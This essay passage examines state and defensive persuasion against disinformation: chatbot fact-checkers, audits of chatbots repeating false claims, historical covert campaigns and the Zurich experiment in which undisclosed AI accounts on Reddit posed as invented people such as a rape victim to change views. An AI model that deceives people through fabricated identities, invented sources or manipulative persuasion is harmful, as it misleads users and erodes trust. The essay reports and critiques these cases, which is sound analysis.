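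A note can mislead people even if X never displays it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly claimed footage of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted.

### Chatbots that people consult

Some defenders respond only when people come to them with a question. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can forward a suspicious message to Cofacts, a chatbot built by civic volunteers, and get back a fact-check if volunteers have written one. In the United States, election chatbots such as VIOLETS and BallotBot also respond only when asked. According to Caltech, Linegar's team is developing similar chatbots with state officials and also exploring social media posts and videos. Evidence about American election chatbots still comes mostly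 from safety tests and paid surveys, which provide little information about voters who choose to use one or those who never would.

Most people who check a rumour with AI will probably ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. Huo reports that in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six of these chatbots with 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Each story had one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. The testers counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

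On average, the chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. But Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, and did not express doubt until the sixth paragraph. Google objected to the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that few people ask such questions.

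The result may not hold for other chatbots or other languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, mainly because they refused to answer. Ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time. In NPR's English-language test, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited Russian state media to support the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed it.

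Performance can also get worse as companies change their products. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard used different questions from NPR, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend.

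These audits assess chatbots' answers but don't measure what users believe afterwards. Still, people already use general-purpose chatbots, which gives them an advantage over an official one. An election office can also improve their answers without running them. Huo cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A clear official page about touchscreen errors, published before the rumour spreads, could therefore reach voters through these chatbots.

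### How many people could an election office persuade?

A rough calculation shows which step matters most. Suppose an election office in a state with a million voters advertises a debunking chatbot on YouTube, and 300,000 of them believe that voting machines flip votes. The number of people moved is the number of believers multiplied by the share who see the advert, the share of viewers who complete a conversation, the share of those whose minds it changes, and the share of the effect that lasts. A person counts as moved if their belief falls below 50 out of 100 and is still below 50 on election day.

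| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience: voters who believe the rumour | 300,000 | 300,000 | Assumed |
| Reached: watch 30 seconds of the advert | 18% | 50% | Low measured, high assumed |
| Engage: complete a conversation | 0.1% | 4% | Both measured, but for different requests |
| Effect: stop believing the rumour | 15% | 25% | Low assumed, high measured |
| Retained: effect left on election day | 50% | 100% | Both measured, but for other beliefs |
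| **People moved** | **4** | **1,500** | Calculated |
| Advertising cost, at $0.05 per view | $9,000 | $25,000 | Price measured, number of views as above |
| **Cost per person moved** | **about $2,200** | **about $17** | Calculated |

The 18% is the share of people shown the YouTube adverts in 2022 who watched for 30 seconds. Using it here assumes that YouTube shows the new advert to every voter. The low engagement figure is the share of emailed voters who joined the study by Velez and colleagues, and the high figure is the share of YouTube viewers who answered a single question. The rate for an eight-minute conversation is probably between the two.

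The high figure for the effect comes from the first DebunkBot experiment. It is the share of believers whose belief fell below 50, minus the same share in the control group. The low case assumes a smaller effect because beliefs about election fraud fell less than average in that experiment. The low figure for retention comes from the trial on antisemitic beliefs, and the high figure comes from the first DebunkBot experiment.

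The advertising cost covers all viewers, because the office can't tell who believes the rumour. It doesn't include building and checking the chatbot. Every $10,000 spent on that work would add about $2,500 per person moved in the low case and $7 in the high case.

Even in the high case, the campaign changes the minds of only 0.15% of the state's voters, and that estimate assumes that believers are as willing as anyone else to talk to an official chatbot. Most of the gap between the two cases comes from engagement, which differs by a factor of 40, while the other inputs together account for a factor of about nine. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would change four more people's minds in the low case, so the office would gain more by reaching voters in a way that doesn't require them to start a conversation. A printed notice sent to every voter would match the high case if it changed the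 mind of one believer in 200.

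## What happened when persuaders hid who they were?

An election office that can't get voters to open its chatbot could send undisclosed personas into the discussions voters are already having. Governments tried versions of this long before LLMs existed. The evidence is limited because outsiders usually learn of such campaigns years later, from incomplete records.

### A radio station with a secret sponsor

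Radio Free Europe began broadcasting to communist Eastern Europe on 4 July 1950, to reach people whose governments controlled the news. It presented itself as the work of private American citizens, but the CIA was secretly subsidising it, as the agency acknowledges in *A Look Back*. This misled Americans as well as listeners abroad, and public fundraising helped to keep the secret. According to *Radio Free Europe's Cost*, an editorial written after the secret came out, one year's appeals reportedly used $12 million to $20 million of free media time and space and brought in less than $100,000.

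About half of Poland listened to the station each week in 1969, and 80% did during unrest in 1971, according to estimates by its former head of audience research that the Cold War Radio Museum reproduces. The Voice of America, which spoke openly for the US government, reached slightly over 10% and then 20%. Researchers based such estimates largely on interviews with travellers to the West, who were hardly typical of their countries. But Johnson and Parta (2008), who had both worked for the station, describe other evidence that the broadcasts mattered in *Communicating with the World of Islam*, including surveys from inside the communist countries and the regimes' efforts to counter the broadcasts.

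Radio Free Europe kept its lead over the Voice of America after its CIA funding became public. Senator Clifford Case disclosed the CIA's role in January 1971, the subsidies ended that year, and Congress began to fund the station openly. During the 1970s its weekly reach in Poland was still 40% to 50%, against 10% to 20% for the Voice of America. By then, at least, its audience didn't depend on hiding its ties to Washington. One likely reason is that the station had hidden very little from its listeners, who always knew they were hearing a Western broadcaster that opposed their governments.

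Secrecy about Radio Free Europe's CIA funding may have been more useful in 1950, when it was meant to protect the mission and its listeners, but it later became a liability. A secret 1969 memorandum, listed in the US State Department's *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty*, called the two stations probably the most successful covert projects aimed at Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. They had cost $350 million over almost 20 years. After the press exposed other CIA funding in 1967, the memorandum says, there were repeated efforts to find a less politically vulnerable way to pay for them.

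### Fake accounts that few people noticed

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that posed as local people and independent news outlets in the Middle East and Central Asia. Nobody claimed the accounts, so there is no official statement of their aim. Their posts promoted the United States and its allies, condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and argued against extremism. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, while Meta named only the United States. Neither company blamed a particular organisation at first, but in November 2022 Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military.

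Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analysed the companies' data on almost five years of covert campaigns. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and some of the Facebook pages had probably bought followers. One fake outlet, Vostochnaya Pravda, promised to debunk myths about Central Asia, but its posts got almost no response.

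Two videos from the Central Asian campaign were exceptions, drawing hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One covered Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other showed an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert. The campaign in Iran also attracted government supporters. When the researchers mapped the covert accounts' followers on Twitter, these communities were as large as those that opposed the government.

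The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data were open about their connection to the US military. Those accounts may have been older or better funded, so this isn't a fair test of openness. Likes and retweets are also a weak measure of what readers believed. Still, a fake local identity did not guarantee an audience.

### From answering a falsehood to spreading one

The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines began partly as a response to disinformation. In March 2020, Chinese officials suggested without evidence that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, and Chinese intelligence operatives used fake accounts to blame a US Army laboratory. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reports that General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special forces in the Pacific, wanted to fight back. The campaign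 aimed to make people in Southeast Asia understand where the virus came from and doubt the still untested vaccines China was offering. American commanders also feared that Chinese medical aid would draw the region closer to Beijing.

From spring 2020, US soldiers and contractors in Florida ran accounts that impersonated Filipinos. Reuters identified at least 300 of them on X. The posts attacked Chinese masks and test kits, and then Sinovac, the main vaccine available in the Philippines for about a year from March 2021. Posts aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East exploited the fear that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which its maker denied. By then the campaign had little to do with correcting China's story about the virus. A senior officer told Reuters that the military had been looking at "how we could drag China through the mud".

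The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. That figure doesn't measure the campaign's effect, because many Filipinos already distrusted China, and concerns about a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had made many wary of vaccination.

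At least six senior American diplomats argued against the operation, but a 2019 order by the defence secretary, Mark Esper, allowed commanders to proceed despite their objections. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that its staff had easily identified the fake accounts. The Pentagon promised to stop the posts about COVID-19 but continued them. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some related posts continued into the summer.

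The Pentagon later restored the diplomats' role and restricted operations aimed at whole populations. Its audit also criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue clandestine influence work.

The Philippine Senate held hearings after the Reuters investigation. Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) cites a document showing that the US Defense Department told Manila it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy and had made "some missteps". A Pentagon spokesman nevertheless said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the particular posts Reuters had cited, but he would not say whether contractors were.

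### Official messages from community groups

Britain's Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) addressed a domestic audience, mostly through real organisations. The Home Office set it up in 2007 as part of its counter-terrorism work, and officials modelled it on a secretive anti-communist department created in 1948, according to Middle East Eye. RICU's campaigns aimed to protect young British Muslims from Islamic State's propaganda by bringing about "attitudinal and behavioural change", according to a Guardian article that the Middle East Forum reposted as *Revealed*.

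Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* reports that Breakthrough Media, a company close to RICU, ran campaigns that appeared to come from independent groups. One of them, Fightback Starts Here, was widely known as a Muslim-led initiative. Statewatch's *UK ‘grassroots’ anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office* notes that an internal catalogue from March 2015 lists another campaign, #MakingAStand, as a "RICU Product". Some of the charities that fronted such campaigns did not know of Breakthrough's role, so they were deceived along with the audience.

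RICU said privately that it was working at "industrial pace and scale", which describes how much it produced. The published accounts contain no reliable estimate of how many people it steered away from extremism.

The harm from exposure is easier to see. After the Guardian's reports in May 2016, critics warned that the programme could alienate the people it was meant to protect. Miller and Massoumi, two academics who submitted evidence to Parliament, argued that some groups' close relationship with the Home Office undermined their claims to be independent. Muslim organisations that opposed extremism on their own initiative could then be suspected of government ties too, and could not easily prove otherwise.

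### AI accounts on Reddit

People wrote the messages in all these cases. The best-documented test of covert AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that did not disclose the use of AI.

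The researchers wanted to measure how dangerous covert AI persuasion could be, not to defend anyone against a campaign. They concluded that platforms should get better at detecting such persuasion. Their results are still relevant to defensive persuasion, because an election office that used undisclosed personas would be doing something very similar.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalised replies, another LLM first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

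| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The AI's very large apparent advantage rests on a loose comparison. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of those 478 replies earned a delta. Even if every excluded reply had failed, the AI's success rate would have been about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. A more serious problem is that the human rate covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones, while the AI drafted 16 replies each time and posted only the best. A delta also records only that someone said their view had changed, in a forum that rewards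 open-mindedness, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

Reddit users had asked for counterarguments and received full ones, which may explain why the effect was so much larger than in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where hidden persuasion barely moved opinions. An election office's personas would mostly talk to people who had not asked for counterarguments.

The AI also wrote as invented people. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum, lists AIs that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* counted more than 1,700 comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 that the moderators released, using an LLM to label them and checking samples by hand.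 In 43% of these comments, the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and in 65% it appealed to experience it could not have had.

Nobody has shown that these inventions made the replies more persuasive. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments' wording, not which ones earned deltas, and the Zurich team had no comparison group of replies that disclosed they came from an AI. Personalising the replies added only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Accounts that disclosed they were AI might have done nearly as well with the same arguments, although experiments on labelling chatbots have had mixed results.

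The researchers wrote that no user had ever raised a concern that AI was behind the comments. But Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts for breaking its rules by the time the moderators published their list.

### The response to the Reddit experiment

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished it. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, but argued that the question was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared. The moderators answered that they would have refused permission. They said OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. They also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without asking the university's ethics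 commission again.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced "formal legal demands".

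The university's ethics commission first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The university later distanced itself, saying in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in 2024 and recommended following Reddit's rules and informing participants as far as possible. The committee now intends to consult online communities before such studies. The researchers issued a fuller apology, and their draft went offline.

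### What AI adds to covert campaigns

In 2025, journalists reported that US Special Operations Command was seeking AI systems that could influence foreign audiences. Such plans show what a military wants to buy, but not whether it has used the system or whether the system works.

AI would solve only some of the problems that earlier campaigns had. It can write thousands of varied messages in any major language, so an operator would need fewer contractors. But the accounts in *Unheard Voice* posted up to 200 times a day in Central Asia, and hardly anyone responded. The Reddit accounts got attention because they joined conversations that already had an audience, and they collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. If AI makes covert persuasion more effective, it will probably do so by taking part in many such conversations at once.

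AI would also make it harder to supervise what the personas say. The Zurich team reviewed every comment and still posted one written as an invented rape victim. A military or election office running thousands of conversations could not review each message, but it would be responsible for every relative and workplace the AI invented.

### Answering in the open

A government can instead answer a hostile campaign under its own name. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American officials published intelligence that Russia was preparing to attack and might stage a fake incident as a pretext. They withheld much of the evidence, so the public had to trust them until the invasion confirmed their main warning.

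The disclosures did not prevent the war, and it is hard to separate their effect on public opinion from that of the invasion itself. But they put the government's reputation at stake, because everyone would have known whom to blame if the warning had been wrong. Someone posting as a fictional Filipino can avoid blame by deleting the account.

Public attribution, in which a government or research group names the operators of a hostile campaign, works in a similar way. It lets people reassess messages they have already seen and lets others challenge the evidence. The main danger is that it can make a weak campaign look powerful, as the argument over Russia's role in the 2016 US election may have done. The United States gave up part of its capacity for this work in April 2025, when the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, which the secretary of state, Marco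 Rubio, accused of censoring Americans.

AI accounts can also be open about what they are, but this may get their comments removed. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account whose profile identified it as an AI that checked facts and started debates. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam, either because they contained links or because the account admitted to being a bot. Later comments received some likes and started some discussions, though one user just replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so this small trial doesn't show whether an open account persuades less than a hidden one.

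### The campaigns nobody has heard about

The known cases may make covert persuasion look less effective than it is. An operation that succeeds quietly is more likely to stay secret than one that platforms catch or angry officials describe to reporters. Reuters has reported, for example, that in 2019 Donald Trump authorised the CIA to spread criticism of China's government on Chinese social media through false identities, but the CIA has not published the results.

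This bias could be strong. Suppose governments run 100 covert campaigns and 20 of them work. If 30% of the failures become public but only 5% of the successes do, the public learns of 24 failures and one success. Only 4% of the campaigns the public knows about would have worked, compared with 20% of all campaigns.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A campaign with a large audience is easier to notice, so the ones that stayed secret may include many that were too small to matter. Officials who run a secret programme can also overstate its success, because outsiders can't check. Radio Free Europe is the clearest success on record, and historians could establish that only after the secrecy ended.

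An election office would still have to consider the consequences of exposure over many years, because a persona that stays hidden in one election can be discovered in the next. If each campaign had a 20% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of five would be exposed would be about 67%. After an exposure, any real resident who defended the county's voting machines online could expect someone to ask whether the election office had made her up.

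## When is defensive AI persuasion justified?

The risk of exposure gives an election office a practical reason not to use fake residents. It is still an open question whether the office would wrong anyone if the fake residents were never discovered, and whether a public body should try to change voters' beliefs at all.

### The case for answering a campaign

Supporters can set out their case in five premises:

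1. Citizens have an interest in not being deceived about how they vote or how they protect their health.
2. A democratic state has a duty to protect elections and public health.
3. If the state stays silent, some citizens will hear only from the attacker.
4. Answering a falsehood leaves everyone free to speak, while banning it does not.
5. AI can write the answer fast enough, and for enough people, to make a difference.

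They conclude from these that a state may, and perhaps must, use AI to persuade its citizens when a hostile influence campaign targets them.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, but those premises also support measures that involve no persuasion, such as paper ballots and public audits. The fourth premise has a long history in American law. In 1927 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood was "more speech, not enforced silence". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court returned to his reasoning in 2012, when it struck down a law against lying about military honours. But Brandeis recommended more speech only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood through discussion. A rumour that starts on the morning of an election leaves very little time, which is why the fifth premise matters.

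The third premise is the easiest to attack, because journalists, parties and civic groups also answer rumours. *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?* (Lepoutre 2019) gives two reasons for the state to do much of the replying. When a falsehood vilifies a group, it is unfair to leave the reply to the people it harms, and they may lack the authority to make others listen. The first reason applies well to poll workers whom a rumour accuses of fraud, but the second applies less well to an election office, because voters who think officials rigged the machines won't believe officials' denials. Republicans responded at least as well to judges and officials from their own party as to a prebunk, so an office may sometimes do more good by giving other people the facts they need to answer a rumour.

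A state can also make things worse by speaking. Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) warn in *Counterspeech* that well-meaning replies to harmful speech easily misfire or backfire. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre prefers answering hate speech to banning it, but calls his own defence of this view "pessimistic". The argument from the five premises therefore supports a duty to answer only where an answer is likely to help. Where an answer is likely to do nothing, the office is at most permitted to give one.

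### Four cases

The argument also leaves open what kind of persuasion the state may use. Four cases help to separate the possibilities.

| Case | Example | Do people know who is persuading them? | Can they decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prebunk | An election office posts an AI-drafted notice, marked as such, on what to do if a touchscreen shows the wrong name | Yes | Yes, by scrolling past |
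| Opt-in chatbot | A voter opens the office's chatbot, which states that it will argue that the machines don't flip votes | Yes | Yes, at any time |
| Tailored policy messages | A foreign campaign promotes counting all ballots by hand, so the state government sends each voter an AI-written message against it, fitted to that voter's profile | Partly, because the message doesn't mention the profile | Only after it arrives |
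| Foreign personas | A defence ministry runs AI personas that pose as residents of another country and argue against a rival power's propaganda | No | Not knowingly |

The political theorist Corey Brettschneider offers a principle for deciding which subjects a state may argue about. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2010), he begins with hate groups, whose speech a state can forbid using its coercive power or criticise using its expressive power. He argues that the state should protect their right to speak and criticise what they say, because the right to free speech rests on the equality that these groups reject. He calls this criticism democratic persuasion. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of his later book of the same name explains that he wants to avoid both an "Invasive State" that coerces people who speak hate and a "Hateful Society" that might result if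 the state stayed neutral.

Brettschneider sets two limits on state persuasion. The means-based limit forbids the state from changing minds by methods that violate basic rights, and citizens must remain free to reject what it tells them. The substance-based limit allows the state to criticise only views that are openly hostile to free and equal citizenship, or that could be reconciled with it only by an implausible argument. The state therefore may not criticise either side of the affirmative action debate, because people on both sides can sincerely appeal to equality. Individual politicians may still take sides when they speak for themselves.

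The tailored messages fail the second limit. A voter who wants ballots counted by hand may be wrong about the cost or accuracy of hand counting, but she isn't denying anyone's equal citizenship. The labelled prebunk and the chatbot are harder to classify, because Brettschneider writes about values and they deal with facts. He thinks other state speech, such as warnings about smoking, may be permissible without being a duty, and a notice about touchscreens probably falls into that category. If a hostile campaign falsely told Black voters that their polling day was Wednesday, correcting it would come much closer to a duty, because the falsehood would deprive them of an equal vote.

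The means-based limit helps less with the foreign personas. Brettschneider defines coercion as threatening people with a sanction to stop them from doing, saying or believing something, which a fake neighbour doesn't do. But his argument starts from the idea that a legitimate state makes its laws in public and owes citizens its reasons for them. A government that hides that it is speaking can't appeal to that idea.

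### Answering without repeating the rumour

Brettschneider's approach also faces a practical objection from the philosophy of language. Mary Kate McGowan argues that it is easier to introduce a topic into a conversation than to remove it. If a public figure calls a group of people parasites, replying that they are not parasites keeps people discussing whether they are. Lepoutre extends this objection to political misinformation. An election office that announces "our machines do not flip votes" could draw more attention to vote-flipping, which may be what the campaign's organizers wanted.

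*Can 'More Speech' Counter Ignorant Speech?* favors positive counterspeech, which states a truth incompatible with the falsehood without mentioning it, and recommends starting before the falsehood spreads. The office could explain in September that every voter checks a paper record before casting it. Fraser replies that the prominence of an idea is the wrong explanation for why counterspeech fails. Experiments on corrections support her to some extent, since repeating a myth while correcting it doesn't seem to strengthen belief in it, but they measured belief, not what people went on to talk about.

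Positive counterspeech also has an ethical advantage, because it informs people without suggesting that their neighbours are liars or foreign agents. But an office could use it to avoid awkward facts. If a scanner really broke down, a cheerful notice about paper records that doesn't mention the breakdown is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Choosing what other people should know

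Leaving out the broken scanner would also be epistemic paternalism if the office did it to keep voters from drawing the wrong conclusion. Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with the example of a judge who withholds evidence of a defendant's past crimes from jurors, without asking them, because they would give it too much weight.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that interference of this kind is sometimes justified because people overestimate their own reasoning. Everyone can see why others should take advice, but few think they need it themselves. The election office faces much the same problem, since the voters who would gain most from its chatbot are among the least likely to open it.

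However, defenders of epistemic paternalism attach conditions to it. As Bernal and Axtell (2020) point out in *Epistemic Paternalism*, Goldman recognised that it matters who controls the information, how much they control and what rights citizens have. Ahlstrom-Vij proposes that an interference is justified if it meets two conditions. Roughly, these are that other reasons, such as moral ones, don't count against it, and that those who interfere have good grounds to think it will leave nobody with worse beliefs and at least one person with better ones.

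The labelled prebunk and the chatbot don't need to meet these conditions if they only add information or respond to a request. But the chatbot does if the office secretly tells it never to mention the broken scanner, because a voter who opened the chatbot didn't agree to that. The office could also hardly show that nobody would end up worse informed. Suppose a voter knows that her precinct reported its results four hours late. The broken scanner would give her an innocent explanation. If she never hears about it, she may start to suspect fraud, which is what the office was trying to prevent. The office can't foresee such effects unless it knows what each voter already believes.

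*Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology* (Jackson, 2020) helps explain a different problem with the tailored messages. It defends the view that two people can share the same evidence and rationally reach different conclusions, for instance because one cares more about avoiding errors and the other about not missing a truth. On such questions, disagreeing with you is no sign that someone has reasoned badly. Interfering with their inquiry then has no clear benefit and may suppress an idea you had not considered.

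Jackson would allow some interference to move people away from conclusions that the evidence rules out, but not to choose among those it permits. For example, the available evidence rules out the belief that votes were deliberately flipped on touchscreens across several states in 2026. It does leave room for disagreement about whether a county should count by hand, because people weigh speed, cost and what observers can see for themselves differently. Jackson's argument doesn't forbid a government to argue openly against hand counting, but it counts against steering voters by choosing which facts each of them sees. Some philosophers won't accept her argument because they deny that evidence ever permits more than one conclusion.

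In the collection that Bernal and Axtell edited, Robin McKenna defends using "marketing methods", rather than evidence and argument alone, to correct false beliefs about subjects such as climate change. McKenna argues that these methods work better than rational persuasion and are less problematic. One example would be a message that connects paper ballots with a conservative's respect for local control. Such a message need not mislead anyone, provided that it would still be accurate if a progressive read it.

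### When true statements manipulate

In politics, manipulation is a more serious charge than paternalism. Noggle (2021) explains in *Manipulation in Politics* that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which a democratic government's legitimacy depends. If officials manipulated voters into trusting the election system, the voters' trust would be poor evidence that the system deserved it.

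Robert Goodin's test, which Noggle discusses, is one starting point for deciding which of the four cases involve manipulation. Goodin counts influence as manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what the person would otherwise have wanted. The foreign personas deceive everyone they talk to, and they meet the second condition whenever they change someone's mind. A debunking chatbot also tries to change what people would otherwise have concluded, but the test doesn't count it as manipulative if it is honest about itself and its evidence. Noggle objects that the test misses some manipulation. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign ran an advertisement that showed a small girl counting flowers, then a nuclear explosion. Many people regard it as manipulative, although it is hard to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear.

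Noggle's own account handles such cases better. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the proper standards for belief, desire or emotion. On this view, the state government manipulates a pensioner if it sends her a message designed to make her more afraid of hand counting than officials think she should be, even if every sentence in the message is true.

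*Interpersonal Manipulation* objects that this account fails in the cases that matter most. With AI persuasion, it could fail if an operator lets a reward model choose whichever reply changes the listener's belief most, without asking why that reply works. The operator doesn't intend to trick anyone, but the system would select a trick as readily as a good argument. An office that wants to avoid manipulation therefore has to care about how its chatbot persuades, as well as avoid bad intentions.

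An AI might manipulate people by giving them too many good reasons. George Tsai argues that rational persuasion can be paternalistic, as when a father who distrusts his daughter's judgement gives her argument after argument for going to law school. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments made far more factual claims than a listener could check at the time. Even if each claim is a reason, whether this is rational persuasion also depends on whether the listener had a chance to assess the claims. An office can reduce the problem by keeping replies short, which didn't make DebunkBot measurably less persuasive.

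Tailoring a message by choosing the most persuasive order of facts may do additional harm, even though every message has to put some fact first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

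### Who decides what is hostile?

Other objections arise because the persuader is a government. It can pay for more messages than its critics, it holds data on every resident, and many people assume that official information is neutral. In the hand-counting case, a group of residents with a website would struggle to be heard against a system that could write to each voter individually, even though nobody had silenced them.

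The greater danger is that "hostile" gradually comes to mean "opposed to the government". The American campaign against Chinese vaccines started with a false story about the origin of the virus and ended by frightening Filipinos about a vaccine. In domestic politics, if a foreign campaign promotes hand counting, a resident who has supported it for twenty years can look like part of an attack. Lahmann and colleagues note that some less democratic governments have already used concern about "bad" information as a reason to restrict speech more broadly. Lee Basham, another contributor to Bernal and Axtell's collection, describes a related pattern he calls "rule by crisis", in which leaders who have lost the public's trust use an emergency to justify controlling what people know.

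In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), Jason Stanley argues that the most troubling kind of propaganda presents itself as serving an ideal while tending to erode it. A secret state campaign "to protect free debate" fits this description if it fills the debate with people who don't exist. Stanley stresses that propaganda can be true and that the speaker may believe it, so requiring a campaign to be truthful would do little to prevent this. He also accepts that emotional rhetoric can support a democratic ideal, as it did when it made white Americans see Black Americans as fellow citizens. On his account, the foreign personas are therefore wrong if they claim to defend open debate, but a moving speech about the right to vote is not.

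An office can guard against drift by defining hostility only by method, such as running fake accounts, and not by opinion, such as supporting hand counting. The state could then expose the foreign accounts and leave alone the residents who agree with them. It would also help if officials asked whether they would send the same message if an honest resident had made the claim. They should also correct falsehoods that help the government, and if they never find any, they are probably not looking. One such falsehood would be a claim that technicians had inspected every machine when they had inspected only half.

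Even these rules could discourage people from speaking. Lahmann and colleagues cite Lepoutre's later argument that suppressing false claims makes people afraid to say anything they aren't sure of, which stifles discussions that might have shown who was right. Automated official replies wouldn't silence anyone directly, but a resident who got one every time she complained about a voting machine might well stop complaining. A published notice doesn't single her out, which is a good reason to prefer it.

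### Does an attack permit what would otherwise be wrong?

Defenders of covert methods often argue that the other side started it. Self-defence can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, but ethicists usually attach two conditions: no less harmful method would work (necessity), and the harm done is not excessive compared with the harm prevented (proportionality).

Self-defence also normally permits harming the attacker, not the victim. This is a serious problem for covert personas in domestic politics, because the voters they deceive are the campaign's targets and haven't attacked anyone. Feeding false information to the operators of a troll farm would be defence in the ordinary sense. Deceiving voters for their own protection is closer to giving a poisoned patient medicine without telling her. Her consent is still needed, even though someone else poisoned her.

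Covert methods are also hard to justify as necessary, because nobody has shown that the deception is needed. Hidden persuasion was far weaker than open persuasion in the eight-week experiment, and the Reddit researchers did not compare their accounts with openly AI-run ones. Proportionality is hard to establish too, because it requires estimating the harm the manipulation campaign would have done.

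An attack can justify honest persuasion that is more intrusive than usual. If an election office texted every voter three times in a day, it would normally be a nuisance. The same messages would be reasonable if someone had forged an announcement that morning that half the county's polling stations were closed. The office would not need to deceive anyone to correct it.

Some governments have treated foreigners as if they were owed less honesty. The best argument for this is that a state has special duties to the people who pay its taxes and obey its laws, but those duties don't cancel its ordinary duties to everyone else. A mother may pay for her own child's schooling and not the neighbour's, but that doesn't entitle her to lie to the neighbour's child.

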